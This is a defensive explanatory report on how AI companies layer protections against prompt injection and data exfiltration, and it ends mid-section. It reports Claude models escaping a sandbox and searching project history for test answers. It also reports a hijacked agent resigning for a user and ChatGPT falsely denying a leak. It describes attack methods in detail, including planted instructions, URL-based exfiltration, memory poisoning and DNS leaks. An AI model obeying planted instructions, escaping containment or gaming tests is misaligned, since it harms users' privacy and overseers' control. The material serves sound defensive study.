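# How AI companies layer their security: trained models, product restrictions and sandboxes

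## The three levels of protection and what they defend against

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Google's Gemini are products built around a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Early versions answered questions in a chat window. Current versions also open web pages, search a user's mailbox, run code and place orders. Products that work through tasks in this way are called agents. These abilities have increased two dangers. An outsider may trick the assistant into handing over its user's data, and a user may get the assistant to help with something harmful, such as breaking into other people's computers. The companies guard against both with several protections at once, so that an attack must get past all of them, an approach security engineers call defence in depth.

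OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (February 2026) places the company's existing safeguards at "the model, product, and system levels", which is a convenient way to sort the protections. The announcement gives examples but does not sort them by level, so this section has to define the levels by how each kind of protection works.

Model-level protection is training that changes what the model tends to do. Suppose someone asks an assistant to research flats to rent, and one listing contains a hidden instruction for any AI that reads it to recommend that flat. A well-trained model ignores the instruction. Product-level protection is the choice of which features, settings, warnings and confirmation steps users get. For example, ChatGPT's agent asks the user before it completes a purchase. System-level protection consists of technical controls outside the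 model. For example, ChatGPT runs code in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits which files, programs and networks the code can reach. All three examples come from OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025).

The line between the product and system levels is blurry. A switch in a settings menu is a product decision, but it protects people only if the system enforces it.

### Anthropic's division

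Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* instead groups risks into three kinds, according to who or what causes the harm. User misuse includes both malice and carelessness, such as running a destructive command without understanding it. Model misbehaviour is a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. External attackers act through the files, tools and network connections the agent uses.

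Anthropic places defences against these risks on three components: the environment the agent runs in, the model, and the external content the agent can reach. The environment corresponds closely to the system level. External content belongs to both the product and system levels, because a company can restrict which outside services a customer may connect and can also scan what those services return. Confirmation steps have no component of their own. Anthropic discusses them as human supervision, an alternative to containment, and has found them fallible because people who see many approval requests pay less attention to each.

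Anthropic and OpenAI group classifiers differently. A classifier is a model, often a small one, that labels inputs, outputs or actions as acceptable or not. Anthropic lists classifiers under "the model", together with training and the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions a company puts before a conversation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists "system level safety classifiers" separately from the refusals trained into the model. OpenAI's grouping makes sense because a classifier sits outside the main model, so engineers can update it, or switch it off for a test, without retraining anything. Anthropic's makes sense because a classifier can be fooled. Like everything else in Anthropic's model group, it affects what an agent tends to do but doesn't limit what the agent could do. This report counts classifiers as system-level protection, though a weaker kind than a sandbox.

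### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection means planting instructions in content that an AI will read, to make it act against its user. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but is usually the victim in a prompt injection, and may never learn that anything happened. Willison (2025) complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection because they do not see an embarrassing chatbot answer as their problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, also counts a user's attempt to override the developer's instructions as "direct" prompt injection, and calls the planted kind "indirect". Here the term means the planted kind.

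The attacker usually wants to exfiltrate private data, which means sending it to someone who should not have it. In November 2025, OpenAI had not yet seen attackers adopt prompt injection to any significant extent. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for it by August 2026.

### Why training alone does not settle the matter

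Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, coined the term prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's input so that the database engine can never interpret the input as a command.

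*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says that language models do not separate instructions from data. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a retrieved document all become one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. His example is a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the system to approve it for interview, and the model receives that sentence in the same sequence as the recruiter's instruction. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the flaw.

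Developers label the text a model receives to show where the user's words begin and where the output of a tool, such as a web page, begins. They train the model to obey the user and to treat tool output only as information. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well these labels hold inside the model. They wrapped identical neutral text in different labels and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise from the model's internal activity which label it was processing. Then they relabelled real user messages as tool output. Across four models, the probe still gave a probability of 76 to 88% that the words were the user's, which showed that the models were relying largely on how the text sounded rather than on its label.

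The same confusion also predicted whether an agent would leak a file. In 1,000 attempts, the attack worked 2% of the time when the planted command scored least user-like on the probe, and 70% of the time when it scored most user-like. The probed models were of moderate size, from 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the result may not fully apply to the largest commercial ones. *ASIDE* (2025), one attempt to repair the design itself, proposes giving instructions and data different internal representations from the start, whereas an ordinary model encodes both alike.

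Training is still useful. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts (or of attacked tasks) in which the attack works, and it has fallen a long way. In OpenAI's automated tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%. Anthropic reports that on an outside benchmark, the success rate against its Claude Opus 4.7 was roughly 0.1% for a single attempt and 5 to 6% after a hundred attempts by an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and adjusts to it. The second figure is more relevant to a determined thief, who can send another email with almost no effort.

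Human attackers found gaps too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public red-teaming competition, in which participants were authorised to attack AI models to find their weaknesses. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models from 2025. Some attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants saw the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages that a real attacker would mostly lack. The rates are better read as a ceiling for one-shot attacks like these than as a forecast.

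### The lethal trifecta

If some injections will get through, security depends on what an injected model can do. For data theft, Willison describes a "lethal trifecta" of conditions: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content that may carry an attacker's instructions, and a way to send data out. An attacker can use an agent with all three to steal data, but not if any one is missing.

The conditions are easier to meet than they sound. Email alone meets two of them, because a mailbox contains private information and anyone can write to it. The way out may not be obvious. Loading an image from a web address can send data to whoever runs that address, and so can a link that the user clicks. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses a similar scheme from conventional security engineering, in which an attacker needs a source (a way to influence the system)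 and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context).

Of these conditions, Willison (2026) considers the assistant's ability to send data out by far the easiest to restrict. The others are harder to remove because people connect an assistant to their private data so that it can use that data, and an assistant that reads nothing written by strangers cannot do much office work. An egress control can enforce this restriction by limiting what may leave a sandbox over the network, often through an allowlist, which blocks every destination not on the list.

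The trifecta rule addresses only data theft. An agent that can't send data out can still delete files or mislead its user, and a jailbreak requires none of the three conditions.

### Fixed rules and judgements

An allowlist is a deterministic protection, a fixed rule that ordinary software enforces whatever the model decides. Training and classifiers, by contrast, are probabilistic protections. They work most of the time but can fail because they depend on a model's judgement. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service clerk who can grant refunds. The clerk's employer trains staff to recognise false stories, but some caller will eventually persuade one of them, so software also caps the refund, however convincing the story is.

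Probabilistic protections miss some harmful actions and block some harmless ones. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a mode in which a classifier approves or stops the agent's commands. The classifier misses about 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task, by Anthropic's figures, and blocks roughly 0.4% of harmless commands. The second figure is the false refusal rate, which normally rises when a company tightens a classifier to miss less. Willison scorns vendors who advertise that their filters catch 95% of attacks, because he considers that a failing grade in web security.

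*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) sorts defences by whether they act at the level of the prompt, the model, the application or the kernel (the core of the operating system). It finds that defences give stronger guarantees when they constrain the agent's behaviour than when they work through the prompt. David C advises designers to focus on safeguards that don't involve a language model.

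Fixed rules are also limited, because they enforce only what someone wrote into them. If an approved destination accepts uploads from strangers, an allowlist will let stolen files through to it. Fixed rules also block legitimate tasks along with theft. A confirmation step falls between the two kinds of protection, because software can guarantee that the question appears, but the answer depends on whether a tired person reads it.

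### One theft, followed through the levels

Suppose an office worker has linked an assistant to her work email through a connector, which lets an AI product read from or act in another service. She asks the assistant to summarise a document from a supplier. One paragraph, written like routine office procedure, contains an instruction to look up a colleague's home address in the mailbox and submit it to an outside website. Security researchers reported a similar attack on ChatGPT in 2025, in which the planted text arrived in an email. OpenAI says that attack worked half the time in testing with one particular user request.

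She or her employer could have prevented the theft at the product level by leaving the email connector off, since there would then have been no address to find. OpenAI advises users to give an agent only the access a task needs and to make specific requests, because a broad one, such as dealing with the whole inbox, leaves more room for planted text to steer the agent.

A system-level classifier can scan the document as it comes in. Anthropic recommends scanning whatever a connected tool returns, but acknowledges that this is imperfect. OpenAI is more doubtful and reports that such filters do not usually catch fully developed attacks, because detecting one amounts to detecting a lie, often without the context needed to recognize it.

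Then the model reads the paragraph, and its training determines whether it complies. In most of the cases that OpenAI knows of, the model refuses and the attack ends there.

If the model is deceived, it will next try to search the mailbox, and permissions can stop it. David C passes on a simple principle: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The supplier has no right to search the worker's mail, so an assistant reading the supplier's document would have none either. This would block the search, but it would also prevent the worker from asking how the document compares with the supplier's earlier emails.

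To steal the address, the attacker still has to get it sent out. The product can show the worker what the assistant is about to send, and where, and ask for her approval. An egress control can refuse the connection because the website is not on the allowlist, even if the attack has completely fooled the model and the worker would have clicked yes. ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode applies this idea by blocking many of the ways data could leave in advance. Logs come last and don't block anything by themselves, though a run of failed calls may show that an attacker is still refining the method. After a successful theft they may not help at all because, as Anthropic points out, the record then shows only an authorised action that went through.

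In theory, the thief has to get past every one of these obstacles. The added safety depends on whether they fail independently, since a paragraph plausible enough to fool the model may well fool the classifier and the worker too. Blocking outbound data also leaves the planted paragraph in the text that the model is summarising. OpenAI warns on its help page for Lockdown Mode, which Willison quotes, that planted instructions can still affect the behaviour or accuracy of an answer. If the supplier had hidden only an instruction to summarise its prices favourably, egress controls would have had nothing to block.

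## ChatGPT's standard protections against data theft

Every ChatGPT user gets some protection against planted instructions by default. OpenAI trains the model to ignore such instructions, runs automated monitors that look for attacks, makes the agent ask the user before certain actions, and checks web addresses before the agent opens them. OpenAI has written most about the training and the address check. Both changed considerably in 2025 and 2026, largely because researchers kept finding ways to bypass them.

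### Ranking instructions by their source

ChatGPT's models receive text from several parties, and OpenAI trains them to rank those parties. System messages from OpenAI come first, then instructions from the application's developer, then the user's requests, and last the output of tools, which includes web pages and emails. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a maths tutor. The developer has told the model to help without giving away the answer, but the user asks for just the answer. The model should offer a first step towards the solution, because the developer outranks the user.

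Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, define the rule in terms of sets. Begin with all possible responses and go through the parties in order of rank. Let B<sub>i−1</sub> be the responses still allowed after the higher-ranked parties have had their say, and C<sub>i</sub> the responses that satisfy the next party. Then:

- B<sub>i</sub> = B<sub>i−1</sub> ∩ C<sub>i</sub>, if the two sets overlap
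- B<sub>i</sub> = B<sub>i−1</sub>, if they do not

If the tutor's pupil asks for a hint in Spanish, the model can satisfy both the developer and the pupil, and it should do so. It should ignore a demand for the answer, because no response would satisfy both.

This rule alone would not prevent theft. An email that tells the assistant to forward a tax form doesn't contradict a user who asked for a summary, since the assistant could do both. OpenAI therefore wants the model to ignore malicious instructions in tool output altogether. The model also has to recognise which party text came from, but Ye and colleagues found that models judge this largely by how the text sounds.

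OpenAI teaches the ranking by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and a grader rewards the good ones. A naive version easily goes wrong because the model may fail a complicated task for reasons unrelated to rank, a grader that is itself a language model makes mistakes, and a model can earn high marks by refusing everything. Guo and colleagues therefore wrote tasks simple enough for a short program to grade, such as never revealing a PIN. An attacker model without safety guardrails writes the conflicting, lower-ranked message. It tries a draft on the current version of the model being trained, checks whether it worked, and revises it until the attacker stops or its budget runs out.

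Some of the tasks are harmless requests that look forbidden. For example, if the instructions include a password and say it isn't confidential, the model should reveal it when asked, and it loses marks for refusing. When the researchers left these tasks out, the average score for handling harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

They applied the full training to GPT-5 Mini, a smaller OpenAI model. The share of attacks it resisted rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's own set of injection attacks against agents, but only from 88% to 91% on an outside benchmark. A perfect score on a fixed set of attacks may mean only that the set has become too easy, so the trial with human attackers is more informative. OpenAI paid 127 remote workers to attack the models and refine their attempts, and those who succeeded at a given task usually shared a $510 bounty. The workers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks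 against the original model and 11.7% against the retrained one, although they made more attempts per task against the retrained model. When a second copy of the retrained model checked each response, their success rate fell to 7.1%.

These tasks involved rules such as keeping a secret or avoiding a word, which is quite different from protecting a mailbox. The retrained model was also an internal experiment, and it scored slightly worse on a measure of user preference (0.40, down from 0.46).

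### An automated attacker for the Atlas browser

Atlas is OpenAI's web browser. In its agent mode, ChatGPT views pages, clicks and types as the user would, often while logged in to the user's accounts. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a language model to find prompt injections that work on this agent. The company again used reinforcement learning, but here it rewarded the model for getting the agent to do something harmful, such as sending an email or making a bank transfer.

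Before finalizing an attack, the attacker model can test a draft in a simulator. The simulator predicts how the Atlas agent would respond to the planted text and returns a full record of the agent's actions and reasoning. The attacker model uses this record to revise the draft and tests it again, often several times. The full record is useful because a harmful task can take tens or even hundreds of steps, and a pass or fail result alone is little help in finding which step went wrong. It also gives OpenAI an advantage over criminals, because the company does not show outsiders the agent's full reasoning.

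In one attack the system found, a planted email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email while working on it, took the instruction as genuine and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI says the attacker model also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports.

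OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against the best attacks, prioritizing those that still succeed. By December 2025 it had released one such version to all Atlas users. Engineers also study records of successful attacks to find weaknesses outside the model, in monitors, standing safety instructions or system-level safeguards. If OpenAI sees criminals using a new technique, it can add that technique to the same process.

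OpenAI gave no figures for how much the December update helped, but *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports measurements for a later, stronger automated attacker. This attacker trains at the same time as the models defending against it, an approach Guo and colleagues had raised as a question at the end of their paper. As the defending models improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks to keep earning rewards. OpenAI tested it on a copy of the public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. A model that holds up well against people may therefore still be vulnerable to an automated search.

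OpenAI has used early versions of GPT-Red to train every production model since GPT-5.3. GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, which come from the user. It did worse against attacks planted in outside content, which GPT-6 Astra now almost always resists. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) points out that such rates describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the odds of a real breach. The attacker in these tests was also closely related to the one used in training.

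### How a web address gives data away

Attackers can use web addresses to get private data out of ChatGPT. When a browser opens a page, it sends the site the page's full address, which sites commonly log. If an attacker gets the model to add a private detail to the end of an address and load it, the attacker can read the detail in the log. As OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out, this can happen in the background, for example when the assistant loads an image, so the user may not see it.

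*OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security researcher's blog Embrace The Red, recounts that the researcher reported the problem to OpenAI in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, and met little interest. OpenAI added a first check that December. The researcher later found ways around it and discovered that the ChatGPT apps for Mac and iPhone did not have it.

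In June 2025 the security company Radware reported another gap. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that reads sources for up to half an hour and writes a report. Users can connect it to Gmail. A planted email led Deep Research to find an employee's name and home address in the mailbox and send them to an outside server as part of a web address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the employer's network could not have seen it. Radware reports that the final version of the attack worked every time in repeated tests, while OpenAI cites a test in which an almost identical email worked half the time.

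The attack got past protections at two levels. The model had refused Radware's early, blunt attempts, but it accepted a request written as routine office procedure. At the system level, OpenAI already restricted which addresses ChatGPT could display images from, but Radware found no similar restriction on pages the agent opened itself.

OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025. After that, ChatGPT could open a web address only exactly as it had received it, so it could no longer insert a user's data into the address. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* explains that ShadowLeak relied on inserting data this way.

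Radware got around the new rule within weeks. Its paper *ZombieAgent* describes an attack in which the planted text supplied a set of complete web addresses, and the attacker could reconstruct the stolen data from the ones ChatGPT opened. ChatGPT didn't break the rule because it opened the addresses without altering them. Radware also planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory, which carries information from one chat to the next, so that the leak continued in later conversations. OpenAI had tried to keep memory separate from connected services such as Gmail by blocking memory in any chat that had already used a connected service, but a chat that used memory first could still use a connected service afterwards. Radware reported the attack in late September, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

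### The link check of January 2026

OpenAI gives two reasons why letting the agent open only well-known sites isn't enough to prevent data theft. First, many reputable sites have redirects, which are links that start on the site's own domain and forward the visitor elsewhere, so an attacker can sometimes route a request through a trusted site to a hostile one. Second, a strict list would block many ordinary pages, and people who see constant warnings learn to click through them without thinking.

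OpenAI's check, called Safe Url, looks at the exact address instead of the reputation of the site. It works like this:

1. A crawler, a program that explores the web as a search engine does, records the public addresses it finds. It has no access to conversations, accounts or other personal data.
2. When the agent is about to open an address by itself, ChatGPT looks for that address in the crawler's index.
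3. If the whole address matches, the agent loads the page automatically.
4. If it does not match, ChatGPT either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user and waits for a decision.

Suppose Ana Silva mentions her home address in a chat and later asks ChatGPT for advice on pruning roses. The crawler already has the page `garden.example/roses` in its index, so the agent opens it at once. Text planted on the page tricks the model into trying to open `garden.example/roses?note=Ana-Silva-12-Mill-Lane`. Many websites would ignore the part after the question mark and return the same page, so Ana would notice nothing, but the site's owner could read where she lives. Because nobody has published the longer URL, it isn't in the index. ChatGPT therefore stops the agent, or shows Ana the URL and warns her that the link is unverified and may include information from her conversation. If the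 site were on a list of trusted sites, both requests would go through.

The check establishes only whether an address was already public, because an address on the open web is unlikely to contain one user's secrets. It doesn't inspect the address for private data, so it is hard to bypass by disguising that data. In ShadowLeak, the model first encoded the stolen details, and according to Radware, the lower layers then received only what appeared to be a harmless string of characters. An address containing an encoded secret would fail this check just as one containing a readable secret would.

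OpenAI promises only that the agent will not quietly leak a user's data through the web address. The page may still contain false information, harmful instructions or attempts to deceive the reader. The check also would not have stopped the resignation letter, because it was sent by email.

An agent could still leak some data through the addresses it visits. The blog Embrace The Red notes that anyone with a large website already has many pages in the index, and an agent's choice among public pages can convey a little information, much as in ZombieAgent. OpenAI acknowledges this in its technical paper on the check. The blog suggests stopping the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, which would make such a leak slower and harder to arrange.

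Harmless pages can fail the check too. OpenAI said in 2025 that ChatGPT asks for approval especially on sites whose owners have opted out of indexing, and a new page may not be indexed yet. Users will therefore see some needless warnings, though presumably far fewer than they would with a short list of trusted sites.

The remaining worry is that the mechanism may not cover every feature. OpenAI says it also applies to navigation and bookmarks in Atlas and to searches and navigation in Deep Research. Small applications inside ChatGPT run in a sandbox that gives similar protection by detecting unexpected communication and asking the user for consent. Embrace The Red warns that the developers of a future feature may not know about the check or may forget to use it. The check has been missing before, in the Mac and iPhone apps.

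### Planning for a model that has been fooled

In March 2026 OpenAI argued that prompt injection has come to resemble social engineering, which means tricking people into breaking security rules. An early attack could be as simple as adding direct instructions for AI agents to a Wikipedia article, and models often followed them. As models learned to ignore such instructions, attackers began to write more like con artists. The ShadowLeak email mentioned a meeting that had supposedly taken place and said the assistant had full authorisation.

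This is why OpenAI compares the agent to a clerk who can issue refunds only up to a set limit. It wants designers to build the controls that a person in the same job would be subject to. The aim is to stop an agent from doing something dangerous, or sending out sensitive information, silently and without safeguards. OpenAI expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person would, but adds that using one is not always feasible or worth the cost.

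The comparison with people is imperfect, but the difference strengthens OpenAI's conclusion. An attacker can rehearse on a close copy of an agent, which a trickster can't do with a clerk. OpenAI showed this when it set GPT-Red against an AI-run vending machine in its office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real machine to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. If an attacker can practise until something works, a low average failure rate is less reassuring, and limits on the damage matter more.

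ChatGPT has several product-level limits besides the link check. The agent asks for confirmation before it sends an email or makes a purchase. Atlas users can start a task in logged-out mode, which keeps the agent out of their accounts. On sensitive sites, such as a bank's, Watch Mode requires the user to keep the tab in view and pauses the agent if they switch away. These controls suit someone who is at the computer, but are less useful to someone who delegates a long task so they can do something else. The automated monitors don't require the user's attention, and OpenAI can update them quickly when it learns of a new attack, but they work only if they detect the attack.

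*Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company LayerX tricked several AI browsers, including Atlas, into bypassing their guardrails. The attack used a web page that posed as a puzzle game and rewarded wrong answers, according to the Chinese trade press report *ChatGPT、Anthropic等六款AI浏览器被曝安全漏洞，用户面临隐私泄露风险* (文少, 2026). Once the agent had accepted the game's rules, it could be led to the user's login details. LayerX informed the companies between October 2025 and January 2026, and OpenAI has since fixed Atlas. The December update came within that period, so it is unclear whether the retrained agent was vulnerable.

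Limits outside the model can also fail. According to OpenAI, testers at CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI systems, found conventional software flaws in one of the company's agent products. CAISI at first thought the product's other security measures made the flaws useless to an attacker. Its testers then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combination worked about half the time.

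Users who want stricter limits can turn on Lockdown Mode, which disables live browsing, agent mode and Deep Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*).

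## ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode and two leaks from its sandboxes

OpenAI launched Lockdown Mode on 13 February 2026 for organisations on its Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. On 4 June it began extending the mode to personal accounts, including free ones, and to businesses that manage their own subscriptions. The mode is optional. It deterministically turns off or limits the features a deceived model could use to send data out, but it doesn't make the model better at recognising planted instructions.

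### What the mode turns off

OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists the features that the setting affects. Most of them can make ChatGPT send a request to a computer outside OpenAI, and whoever runs that computer can read it.

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode | How data could leave through it |
|---|---|---|
| Live web browsing | ChatGPT reads only stored copies of pages | A site receives the full address that ChatGPT requests, which may contain private data |
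| Images in answers | ChatGPT may not display images or fetch them from the web | Loading an image sends its address to whoever hosts it |
| Deep Research, including shopping research | Off | It opens many pages while the user is doing something else |
| Agent mode | Off | The agent can fill in forms and send messages |
| Network access in Canvas, ChatGPT's workspace for editing text and code | Users cannot approve it | Code written there could send data to a server |
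| File downloads | ChatGPT cannot fetch files to analyse | Fetching a file requires a request to the server that holds it |
| Live connectors | Blocked on personal accounts where they conflict with the mode's protections; administrators decide in managed workspaces | A search or a new entry in an outside service may expose data to other people |

ChatGPT can still analyse files that users upload. It can also generate images, because that doesn't involve fetching anything from an outside website.

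### How cached browsing works

Web browsing is the only feature on the list that OpenAI rebuilt instead of blocking. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads cached (stored) copies of web pages, and no live request leaves the network OpenAI controls.

In the earlier example, someone planted an instruction for ChatGPT to add Ana Silva's home address to the web address of a gardening page. With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT would look for that longer web address in the cache. It would probably find nothing, since nobody had published such a page. More importantly, the request would go only to OpenAI's computers, so the owner of the gardening site would have no record of it.

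Cached browsing is stricter than the standard link check, which lets the agent load a page live if its address is already public. It also keeps a site's owner from seeing which public pages the agent visits.

Because Lockdown Mode searches stored copies of web pages, results may be old, incomplete or unavailable. This makes it poorly suited to questions about today's train delays or share prices.

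### What the mode leaves open

Planted instructions can still reach the model through a stored web page or an uploaded file. They can distort an answer, such as the summary of a contract, without any data leaving the conversation.

The mode also doesn't change how memory works or whether users can share a conversation. Radware's ZombieAgent attack planted instructions in memory that carried over into later chats. On a personal account, the user can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, and an instruction stored in memory could in principle take effect there. Lockdown Mode doesn't change the network access of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, either.

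OpenAI expects Lockdown Mode to substantially reduce the risk of data theft but doesn't guarantee to prevent it. It warns that data could still leak through apps the customer has enabled, unforeseen combinations of features, or new techniques.

### Controls for organisations

In a managed workspace, an organisation's shared ChatGPT environment, people get Lockdown Mode through a role. A role is a set of permissions that the workspace's owner assigns to a person or group. OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT* explains that the permissions from ordinary roles add up, so someone in two groups can search the web if either group's role allows it.

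Under that rule, a finance director in Lockdown Mode could regain live browsing by joining a project group whose role allowed it. OpenAI therefore applies Lockdown Mode separately, so its restrictions hold whatever the person's other roles permit. Only an owner can assign the Lockdown Mode role or remove someone from it.

On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode automatically restricts apps, which in OpenAI's terminology include connectors. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* reports that connectors can still use data ChatGPT has already synchronised, but that the mode blocks live access and any action that writes to the outside service. In managed workspaces, the mode doesn't automatically disable every app, because some organisations depend on them for critical work. Administrators choose which apps people in Lockdown Mode can use, and which actions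 are allowed within each app. They could, for example, let ChatGPT read a calendar but not add anything to it. If an organisation assigns the Lockdown Mode role without restricting its apps, its staff could have more ways to lose data than someone with a personal account.

To help administrators choose, OpenAI grades app actions by risk:

- **High risk:** any reading or writing in an app that the organisation doesn't trust, and writing in a trusted app when an attacker might be able to see the result. OpenAI advises against allowing these in Lockdown Mode.
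- **Medium risk:** reading from a trusted app, searching an index of company content that administrators manage, and writing in a trusted app when only trusted people can see the result. OpenAI advises caution.

The grading has no low-risk category. Writing is riskier than reading because it leaves something behind for others to find. For example, if a company shares a document with a supplier, planted text could cause the assistant to put an employee's salary in a comment, where the supplier can read it. This theft doesn't require a connection to a suspicious website. Reading is also risky because it can give a deceived model the private data that the attacker wants.

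To apply these grades, an administrator has to know who can see each shared folder and channel, which is difficult in a large organisation. OpenAI advises leaving a write action off unless the administrator can confirm that attackers cannot see its effects. OpenAI also provides approval settings and domain restrictions for individual apps.

Enterprise and Edu customers can use compliance logs to track app use, the data people share with apps and the sources they connect. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* describes the logs as append-only, meaning new events can be added but nobody can edit old ones. Customers can feed the logs into their own software for detecting leaks and attacks. The logs are delayed by minutes, according to OpenAI, so a security team could notice a problem fairly soon after it occurs.

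OpenAI keeps these logs for only 30 days, so a company that wants a longer history has to download them continuously. The logs can include employees' messages, even from chats locked with a PIN, so only a workspace owner can grant access to that part of the logs. Lockdown Mode doesn't change what they contain.

### Elevated Risk labels

Together with Lockdown Mode, OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels for certain features in ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex, such as the setting that gives Codex internet access. The label comes with an explanation of what the feature changes, what could go wrong and when using it is appropriate. The most common danger is prompt injection.

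Although the labels don't block anything, a customer who turns on a labelled feature has fewer assurances from OpenAI if something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* states that the company offers these features as optional early access, outside its standard representations and warranties.

At launch, OpenAI said it would remove a feature's label once security advances had sufficiently reduced the risks for general use, and that it would keep updating which features have labels. OpenAI makes these judgements itself, and neither the announcement nor the help page sets a measurable threshold, such as a maximum attack success rate. If OpenAI removes a label, users won't know what evidence persuaded it that the feature was safe enough.

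### A leak through name lookups

A week after launching Lockdown Mode, OpenAI finished repairing a leak in the sandbox where ChatGPT runs Python code, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. OpenAI had described this sandbox as unable to make direct outbound network requests. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026), from the research arm of a security company, confirms that the sandbox blocked ordinary connections, but it still allowed name lookups, which find the numerical address for a website's name. Computers outside the sandbox handle these lookups, so each request has to leave the sandbox, and the researchers showed that the requests could carry private data.

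OpenAI had wrongly assumed that a sandbox without ordinary connections could not send data out, and this mistake weakened other protections too. When a ChatGPT feature sends data to an outside service in the approved way, the user sees what will be sent and where, and can refuse, but no such request appeared here. According to Check Point Research, the model also operated as if the sandbox were closed, so it did not identify the leak as a transfer that it should resist or ask about.

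The researchers demonstrated the leak with a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that someone sets up with their own instructions and files for others to use. They set theirs up as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results that included the patient's name, described some symptoms and received a normal-looking assessment, while the patient's identity and the assessment went to the researchers' server. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT confidently answered that it had not.

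An attacker could also have taken the user's messages, text from uploaded files, or summaries of long contracts, which may be more useful to a thief than the contracts themselves. The channel worked in both directions, so the attacker could also run commands inside the sandbox without going through the model's safety checks.

An attack could start when a victim opened a malicious GPT or pasted in a prompt that someone had advertised online as a productivity trick or a free way to unlock paid features. It did not require a hostile email or web page. Training a model to distrust web pages and emails is of limited use against pasted prompts, because the model receives them as the user's own words.

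Check Point Research demonstrated the flaw but reported no real attacks that used it. OpenAI told the researchers that it had already found the underlying problem itself, and it fully deployed the fix on 20 February 2026. Check Point published its findings on 30 March but did not report whether Lockdown Mode would have stopped the leak. The mode still lets ChatGPT analyse uploaded files, so it may well have left the affected sandbox running.

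Check Point concluded that companies need an independent security layer on top of what an AI vendor provides. It sells security products, so it has an interest in giving that advice. Still, the user in the demonstration had no good way to discover the leak from inside ChatGPT, which showed no warning and gave a false answer to a direct question.

In September 2026, Check Point reported another hidden path, which ran between the sandboxes of different ChatGPT accounts. A planted instruction could make a victim's session retrieve data from a connected Gmail account and pass it to a stranger's session, according to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026). TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that OpenAI has also closed that path.

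### A way around Lockdown Mode

In February 2026, the month Lockdown Mode launched, OpenAI added a web page preview to ChatGPT. When a chat contains HTML, the code that defines a web page, the user can view the page within the conversation. The code may be malicious, so OpenAI runs it in a sandbox that prevents it from accessing ChatGPT's cookies and stored data. If the code tries to contact an outside site, ChatGPT asks the user for approval.

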